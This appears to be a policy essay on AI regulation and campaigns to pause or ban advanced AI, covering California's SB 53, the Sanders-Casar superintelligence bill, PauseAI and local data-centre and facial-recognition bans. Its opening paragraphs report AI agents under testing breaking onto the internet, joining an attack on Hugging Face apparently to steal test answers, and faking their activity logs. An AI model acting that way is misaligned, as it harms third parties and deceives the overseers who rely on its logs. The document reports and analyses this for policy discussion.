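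SB 53 faced a harder case that summer. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, they found a way onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the state could perhaps have argued that the law required a report, but its wording made that difficult.

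The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers it had invited, who had agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It would at least have required an outside audit whether or not OpenAI wanted one, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had since signed SB 53. The spokesperson was using the weaker law to defend the veto of the stronger one, much as Mathiesen warned would happen with positive reforms.

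Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack. There is still very little evidence about enforcement, because the state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, the month New York's law takes effect. Money may also be a problem. California's Justice Department told legislators that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff, and could not do the work without extra funds.

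The European Union passed a much broader law, the AI Act, in 2024 and then delayed part of it. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and that November the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. European critics won stricter requirements than the Californians did, but companies that had failed to defeat the law still managed to postpone part of it.

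### Companies ask for stricter laws

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would close part of the gap that OpenAI's own agents had exposed. It would also require fairly little new effort from OpenAI, because the company says it has already expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing.

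Axios' *AI's manifesto war* collected proposals that other executives had published in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. The tests would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help Chinese companies catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought it safer to spread powerful AI widely than to leave it to a few companies and governments.

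The companies also took different sides in the 2026 elections. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two political groups that would oppose politicians sceptical of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well. But it found that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, so it is hard to tell from the results what the money achieved. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes a strong federal law more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

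### Newsom's second attempt

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also recently signed two laws setting standards for outside organisations that check AI systems.

The resulting recommendations came out in November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI that designs its own successors without human input. Some of these proposals go further than the bill Newsom vetoed. But they are only recommendations, and he leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his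 successor will decide whether to adopt them.

The sponsors of SB 53 can cite this as evidence that a modest law can grow, though the hacking incidents probably did more to change Newsom's mind than anything companies had disclosed under the law. Wiener and Bores have also raised their demands. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they and other legislators called the incidents "a warning shot" and asked the companies to slow down, though Wiener still did not support a full pause.

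### Success or capture?

The companies' support for safeguards is partly a success for their critics. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the concerns behind it as science fiction, and two years later OpenAI was asking for a stricter version of the law that replaced it. But OpenAI changed its position only after its own agents had attacked another company, so its critics' arguments don't fully explain the change.

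There are also signs of regulatory capture. The companies have mostly asked for rules they already follow, rules they would help run, or rules that would also hold back their competitors. Such rules can still be useful. Requiring companies to monitor dangerous models helps even if OpenAI can easily comply. The November recommendations are a better test of the companies' motives, because they would let state officials set standards and shut down a model against its developer's wishes. If OpenAI and Anthropic support those powers in the legislature, it will be much harder to dismiss their interest in regulation as self-serving.

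The experts who advise the state also move between government, research institutes and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's 2025 working group, now works at Anthropic. He also contributed to *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 guide to carrying out SB 53. Its lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of the guide's advisers has since joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves came after the work, and they don't show that anyone slanted it. But few people know enough to write such rules, and the companies can pay them far more than the state can.

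## Campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI

The safety laws in California and New York let a company build AI as powerful as it likes if it publishes a plan and reports certain incidents. Some critics instead want governments to stop the most powerful AI altogether. In 2023 they asked for a six-month pause, and in September 2026 two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban with prison terms. No national government had adopted either measure by December 2026.

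### How the demand grew

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. If the laboratories refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

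"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, asked for a temporary halt to one kind of research while people worked out precautions, as Paul Berg's letter had in 1974. Berg's signatories included the scientists whose experiments would have to stop, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, and no company paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, set up an AI company the same month. In May the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but asked for no particular action.

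Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because he thought its demands were too modest. He wanted governments to enforce an indefinite worldwide halt, if necessary with air strikes on data centres that violated it.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI that spring as an online chat group. It now has national groups in more than fifteen countries. They want a treaty that would halt the development of advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

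The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 had no time limit, but it covered fewer systems than the 2023 letter. It applied only to AI that exceeds people at nearly everything, while the letter would have stopped every system more powerful than GPT-4, which by 2026 would have included almost every leading product. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

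In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. The bill quotes both the letter and the statement as reasons to act. Six months later Sanders was sponsoring a ban on superintelligence.

| | What would stop | What would let it start again | Who would enforce the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open letter, March 2023** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The end of a pause of at least six months | The companies, or governments if they refused |
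| **PauseAI** | Development of advanced general-purpose AI | Knowledge of how to keep it safe and under control | Governments, under a treaty |
| **Statement, October 2025** | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and strong public support | Not specified |
| **Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026** | Superintelligence, and systems with traits that could lead to it | For superintelligence, only a new law | A new US department and the courts |
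| | Other advanced AI | Safety rules from the new department | The same |

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would have to submit a plan before developing one of these advanced systems and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public.

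Under the bill announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Sanders' office compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

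The bill would abolish superintelligence and reform other advanced AI through a licensing system much like the one for American nuclear reactors, with one approval before work begins and another before the product goes into use. If Congress passed only the licensing system, the law would still be far stricter than SB 53.

A ban on superintelligence depends on being able to recognize it. In an early September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. When they unveiled the bill, an Associated Press report, published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the test as whether a system exceeds human ability. The difference is large, because an AI that did most office work about as well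 as a person would be banned under the first wording but might be allowed under the second. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, an ability that nobody could safely test in full.

Because it would be too late to act once superintelligence existed, the bill also bans any system with a "precursor characteristic", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design biological weapons and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them.

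*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' own press release says current models can already automate research and hack into computers, another of the six traits. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading models at once, leaving little for its temporary pause to cover. Casar has said the bill would not stop all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. A program that only reads X-rays would presumably still be legal. But the models most people use are general-purpose, and their owners could not easily prove them incapable of deception.

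The sponsors could fix some of this by using a threshold that officials can measure, such as the computing power used in training, as California does. Computing power is a cruder guide to danger, since a small model can have a dangerous ability, but developers would at least know in advance whether they were committing a crime. That matters more because the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason.

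The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. With Democrats about to control both houses, Casar, one of the ban's two sponsors, told an interviewer in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. He thought some Republicans might support this narrower measure.

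### Who is campaigning

On 20 October 2026 activists held a national walkout to "Freeze AI Now" in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200, though turnout may have been higher elsewhere.

The organisations behind the walkout are much larger than the crowd it drew. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national unions founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. The partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union. Their complaints range from lost jobs and surveillance to human extinction. They want a freeze to give the public and Congress time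 to set rules, so the moratorium is meant to lead to reform.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, attracted an even broader group in March. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. Supporters found it harder to agree on a law. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the declaration, but when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the alliance's chief executive praised them for taking the danger seriously and asked for "a more measured approach".

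PauseAI's largest protest of 2026 was a February march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. It drew about 300 people, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest so far. The global organisation had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and in mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October. Technology companies and investors opposing AI regulation in the 2026 elections had pledged more than 300 times what the organisation spent in those three years.

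### What people tell pollsters

Polls suggest far more support for a pause than the marches do. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause in several ways, and between 58 and 61 per cent were in favour. When the research group Rethink Priorities then asked a similar question in more neutral words, support fell to 51 per cent, with 25 per cent against.

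The Future of Life Institute's own poll, published with the 2025 statement, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want safety tests with people who want abolition, and someone in the first group could easily oppose the Sanders and Casar bill.

Rivalry with other countries also complicates public opinion. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, yet 79 per cent said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Campaigners and companies could therefore both cite the survey accurately. These polls all predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which have probably made people more worried. But they measure what people will agree to when asked, and politicians also want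 to know whether people will remember the issue when they vote.

### The case for asking for a ban

Campaigners for a pause say critics should ask for what they think is necessary. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone but asks only for a published safety plan makes the danger sound about as serious as a data leak, and listeners may reasonably conclude that a safety plan is enough.

PauseAI's leaders say a movement needs one clear demand, because volunteers cannot rally behind a long list of policy options. They also think the belief that nobody can stop AI keeps people from trying. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, told them that she agreed but needed more public support before she could act. On this account, experts have already made the argument, but too few voters care about it.

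Statements by AI company leaders have given campaigners another argument. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei said something similar about slowing down. If each company would stop provided the others did, a binding law or treaty could provide that assurance, which no company can get alone.

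### Enforcement, China and lost benefits

A ban is only useful if someone can tell when a company has broken it. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips in enormous data centres, and very few companies can make such chips, so governments could track them. Tracking chips is a good way to detect violations for now, but it will become less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. It also does nothing about existing models, which anyone with a copy can hide.

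Most American politicians worry more about China. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department towards such agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

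PauseAI can answer the objection about China better than the bill's sponsors can, because it asks for a treaty that binds everyone. It can point to senior Chinese scientists who have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and to a 2025 Chinese government framework that lists loss of control among the dangers. The bill would start a pause in the United States without waiting for China. If Chinese developers carried on, the United States would lose some of its lead, and perhaps some of its bargaining power, before talks produced anything.

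The benefits lost by delaying advanced AI may be very large too. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 30 million lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Evan Hubinger estimates that chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. If he is right, the delay would need to remove only about a twenty-fifth of the risk.

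The disagreement is mostly about whether a pause would make AI safer. Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposals is that researchers could not have used the time. That objection is weaker now that he has delayed a model himself, partly to improve its alignment. A pause could still increase the danger if only the most careful developers obeyed it.

### Lost access, and the fear of violence

Some people who work on AI safety think street protest will lose them the trust of officials and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who warned that protest exposes reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, feared that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who misunderstood the problem. He gave the argument over data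 centres' water use as an example. Two months before the walkout, Irreplaceable had begun building such an alliance, and some of the signs outside OpenAI were about water.

So far, demanding a ban does not seem to have lost campaigners much access or support. PauseAI's German group has briefed more than 40 members of the federal parliament. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The campaigners do lack the insiders' access to unreleased models. But a group that has asked a company to stop has little reason to soften its criticism in the hope of being consulted. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the climate movement had taught him not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative".

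A violent supporter could do much more harm to the campaign than a badly informed one. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after reports of a threat from an activist, said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence in public statements. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, which rules out even the peaceful trespass that the Clamshell Alliance used at Seabrook. Others have looked for legal forms of protest that are harder to ignore. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could dismiss a one-day protest.

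Opponents sometimes say that anyone who really believed AI might kill everyone would resort to violence, and that talk of extinction is therefore dangerous in itself. Campaigners reply that violence would be ineffective as well as wrong, because an attack on one laboratory would leave the others running and turn the public against a law, the only thing that could stop them all. Yudkowsky did propose air strikes, but by governments enforcing an agreement, and he has rejected violence by individuals.

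### The nuclear freeze of 1982

Irreplaceable took its slogan from the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. It writes on its website that a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The crowd was about that size, but the two governments took much longer to step back and never agreed to a freeze.

Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote the founding document of the nuclear freeze campaign in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the new missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Both would keep the weapons they had. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and in 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour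 in May 1983, but that autumn the Senate rejected the idea. The United States then began placing new missiles in Western Europe, and in 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election, carrying 49 states.

In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. For those weapons, this went further than a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Others emphasise Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, and Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. If Wittner is right, the outcome was close to what Gamson calls pre-emption, in which a movement makes gains without being recognised.

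The nuclear freeze campaign is a better precedent for PauseAI's demand for a treaty than for a pause in one country, because Forsberg never asked the United States to stop alone. Her problem was also much easier, because two governments owned nearly all the weapons and satellites could photograph missile silos. By contrast, several private companies are racing to build advanced AI, and satellites can't show what a model can do. Protests against AI have also never drawn close to a million people.

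### The protests against modified crops

Supporters of a pause also cite Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, which campaigners won without a disaster or huge crowds. Like the AI companies, Monsanto was rich and well connected. Small, theatrical protests attracted heavy press coverage, as some of PauseAI's have. An unrelated scandal over BSE (mad cow disease) helped the crop campaigners, whereas AI campaigners can point to incidents involving AI itself.

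The comparison with genetically modified crops is less encouraging about who has the power to stop the technology. European governments could block the crops because companies needed their approval, but in most countries a company needs no approval to train an AI model. Supermarkets could drop modified ingredients at little cost, whereas many people use AI every day and would notice if it disappeared. They could keep using current models under a ban on future ones, but only if its drafters defined the forbidden systems more narrowly than Sanders and Casar did.

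The crop campaigners' success is evidence that a movement can stop a technology, but not that it should, and they were largely wrong about the safety of the food. They also stopped the crops only in Europe. That was still a victory for a French farmer who did not want modified maize next door, but stopping advanced AI in only one region would be no use to someone who thinks that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

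## Local bans on data centres and facial recognition

While the Sanders and Casar bill was pending in Congress, American towns and cities were passing their own bans. In November 2026 voters in dozens of communities opposed the large data centres that companies use to train and run AI. Since 2019 city councils have also banned their police from using facial recognition, software that compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces.

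### Forty-one measures

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures, and that 77 per cent of voters overall sided against the data centres.

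Only some of the other forty results were bans. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia in which voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped the industry. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, including some of the strictest. Granville, Urbana and Piqua banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A 25-megawatt data centre running constantly would use about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes, so that limit still allows fairly large ones.

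### How Trenton voted for a ban

Trenton, a city in south-western Ohio with about 8,200 registered voters, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. That December it certified a site for the property developer Prologis, which planned four buildings with a total demand of 250 megawatts. The site is near homes, football pitches and farmland.

Residents of Trenton, Ohio, first asked for a pause. *Opposition and Moratorium Petition re: Trenton, Ohio data center project* requested a halt of at least twelve months on permits and construction. Residents made similar requests to the city and to Prologis, and both refused, resident Barry Blankenship told the Cincinnati radio station WVXU (2026). In July his group, Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, petitioned to amend the city's charter to ban building data centres above 25 megawatts within city limits.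 The amendment has no end date and no condition for lifting it, so it amounts to abolition for large data centres in Trenton.

The campaigners complained about noise, water use, pollution and electricity bills. Blankenship, who lives half a mile from the site, objected to its location rather than to AI. In WVXU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026), he said he wanted a ban "because of its location, not about what it is", and mentioned a school, a park and several neighbourhoods nearby.

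The city made a financial case for the data centre. Prologis promised 120 full-time jobs by the end of 2035 and raised its payroll commitment from $5 million to $9 million a year after complaints that the pay was too low. In return, the council cut property tax on the new buildings by 75 per cent for fifteen years. The city estimated that Trenton and its schools would collect about $1.3 million a year during that period and $4.9 million a year afterwards (WYSU, *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center*, 2026). The difference is roughly $29,000 a year for each promised job. One resident asked why the city would give a tax break to a project whose main attraction was its tax revenue. The mayor replied that the company would not come without it.

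In August the council in Trenton, Ohio, refused to put an amendment banning data centres to a vote. It said the petition had only 336 valid signatures and needed about 820, a tenth of all registered voters. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution required a tenth of the votes cast at the last municipal election. Since 1,277 people had voted, 128 signatures were enough, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* explains. On 3 November about 80 per cent of voters approved the ban.

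Credit for this policy win is unusually easy to assign, because the council had refused both the moratorium and the vote. There is also no sign of co-optation. It is unclear whether the ban will stop the Prologis project. Blankenship had said in July that it would not, but after the vote lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the developer's zoning certificate. Prologis sued on 12 November, arguing that the city could not withdraw approvals on which it had already spent more than $42 million. A week later residents asked to join the case. The city had promised to defend the amendment, but the residents argued that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*).

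### Do the votes slow AI or move it?

Nobody seems to have measured how much computing power these votes have delayed. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* says only that the effect on AI "could be substantial" if such measures restrict construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 20 gigawatts. At full power the Trenton project would use a little over 1 per cent of that average, so losing one such site matters little if the company can find another.

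Developers can usually get around a local ban. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the Trenton vote also blocked a plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project. But that land lies in two neighbouring townships, where Trenton's charter does not apply, and Amazon might still build there if it could get water and power without the city's help. Many of the new bans are in places where nobody had yet proposed a data centre. Projects whose developers have already applied may also escape new restrictions. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre under the old zoning rules nine days after the election, because the developers had applied before the city tightened those rules in October.

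So far, the votes have probably moved more construction than they have prevented. Moving a project still takes time, because developers need land with a large power supply, and a second-choice site may have to wait longer for a connection. Refusals are also spreading. By August, more than 25 towns in New Jersey had banned data centres and at least a dozen more had proposed doing so, according to *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026).

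A statewide halt would be much harder for the industry to avoid than a local one. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, although she conceded that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given the effects of large data centres elsewhere. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Georgia is one of the main centres of new construction, so a halt there would be a far better test than Trenton of whether the industry can go elsewhere.

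The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed both AI researchers and their populist opponents, told the podcast host Qureshi that she thought data centre protests were the only levers people felt they had, though not "the smartest levers to make AI safer". Moving a data centre from Ohio to Texas spares the neighbours in Ohio the noise but does not make the AI safer.

### The case against safeguards for facial recognition

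In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition, when its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 for the ordinance. The same ordinance let agencies use other surveillance technology, such as licence-plate readers, if the board first approved a policy for it. The supervisors therefore judged safeguards sufficient for licence-plate readers but not for facial recognition.

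The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger had argued for treating faces differently in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. People cannot easily hide or change their faces, and a camera can record them from a distance without their knowledge. Governments already hold millions of photographs from driving licences and passports, and cameras are widespread, so adding the software costs little. Hartzog and Selinger thought that procedural rules would let the technology spread while people got used to it.

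A city that requires a warrant for each facial recognition search must still buy the software, connect it to a database and train officers. It can then extend the searches from murder to shoplifting just by changing its policy, and a frightening crime may prompt it to do so. A ban prevents the city from building the system. Mathiesen made the same argument against positive reforms of prisons.

Critics who objected to inaccuracy faced a similar problem. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but for less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Their study did not test face matching, but it made bias a central public objection to face software. Companies could answer that objection by improving their products, but people who feared mass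 surveillance had more to fear from a system that recognised everyone equally well.

Supporters of regulation reply that a ban also prevents searches that would identify a murderer or a missing child, and that good rules can prevent the worst mistakes. Detroit is their best example. In 2020, a false match led its police to arrest Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Under a 2024 settlement, officers may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone. The rule addresses what happened to Williams but does nothing for people who object to being searchable at all.

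### Companies pause their sales

IBM left the general facial recognition business in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of its software, Rekognition, for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

The pauses gave campaigners some credibility, since companies that had stopped selling the technology could hardly dismiss its critics as hysterical. They had less effect on police work, because specialist firms such as Clearview AI and NEC went on selling. Microsoft had also supported a law that Washington state passed that March, which allowed public agencies to use facial recognition with human review, public reports and, for continuous tracking, usually a warrant. These were the kind of safeguards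 that ban advocates had warned would make the tool permanent. The bill's sponsor in the state senate worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, which had wanted a moratorium, opposed the bill.

### Cities that changed their minds

More than a dozen other cities followed San Francisco, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Portland also banned facial recognition in private businesses open to the public. Then murders rose sharply, and some governments eased their restrictions. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia imposed a near-ban on local police use in 2021 and replaced it with a set of rules a year later.

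Later events in New Orleans support the case against safeguards. The 2022 rules did not permit the police to scan crowds for wanted people, but in 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had for two years received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. Police also evaded bans. The same newspaper had reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. But it found only five such requests in San Francisco and thirteen in Austin, which suggests that the bans greatly reduced use without ending it.

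In 2026 the movement was gaining ground again. Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, reports that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, though prosecutions that relied on it continue. Some cities have turned against licence-plate readers. Tempe, Arizona, banned them in October, and San Diego's council voted to remove them in November. San Francisco, which had thought it could control the readers with rules, tightened its rules instead. A privacy advocate called the changes "performative", and Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, notes that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches.

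In September five Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition and to withhold some grants from states that do not ban it too, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). Versions of the bill have failed since 2020. The European Union passed a wider prohibition. Since February 2025 its AI Act has forbidden police to identify people by their faces in public in real time, but it makes exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes, which are among the uses police most want.

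### Why a town can pass what Congress cannot

The number of signatures required explains part of it. Trenton's campaigners needed 128, while a proposed constitutional ban on large data centres throughout Ohio needed 413,487, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The statewide campaign missed the 2026 ballot, though 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll. Its next attempt will be harder because the requirement is a tenth of the votes cast for governor, and record turnout in November raised it, Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. Trenton's petition needed few signatures because turnout at a city election had been low.

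A data centre is also a visible building, and its neighbours bear the noise while AI users everywhere share the benefits. Those neighbours can confront the people responsible at the next council meeting. The mayor of Andover Township, New Jersey, first supported a data centre, then backed a ban after a video of residents berating him spread widely. He decided that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness". Few members of Congress have to face angry constituents in person over superintelligence, which nobody can see.

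Visibility does not explain the bans on facial recognition, which is mostly invisible. But the target was narrow, and the city was the customer. San Francisco's supervisors only had to tell their own police what not to use, without defining AI or regulating a company. The police had already stopped testing the software, so the ban put little burden on them at the time, much as Mendocino's ban on modified crops had put little burden on its farmers. Local bans on data centres and facial recognition did not require anyone to decide whether America could risk falling behind China.

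Courts and states can often undo local action. Petitioners in Frederick County, Maryland, gathered more than 21,000 valid signatures for a vote on a data centre zone, but a judge ruled that the county's charter did not allow one, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*. States can also override local rules, as they did with seeds after Mendocino's vote. In November 2014, 59 per cent of voters in Denton, Texas, backed a ban on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The state legislature overrode the ban within seven months, and the city repealed it. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a city could not enforce its own drilling permits against a company with a state licence. Ohio's legislature could use that case as a model if it wants the data centres more than Trenton does.

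## What studies of other movements show about moderate and radical demands

People remember campaigns such as Austria's partly because they succeeded, so these campaigns cannot show how often ambitious demands succeed. A fairer test would pick protest groups at random, including forgotten ones, and compare what they asked for with what they got. William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* is still the best-known attempt. Social scientists have since run experiments on how one group's behaviour changes public support for another, but nearly all of them varied the groups' tactics rather than their demands.

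### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson chose his groups at random from hundreds that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945. According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, 58 per cent won acceptance, new advantages or both. The sociologist Fuller says that 49 per cent won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Together the figures imply that failure was much more common in the sample than co-optation, Gamson's term for winning acceptance alone. About five groups were co-opted, while 22 won neither acceptance nor new advantages.

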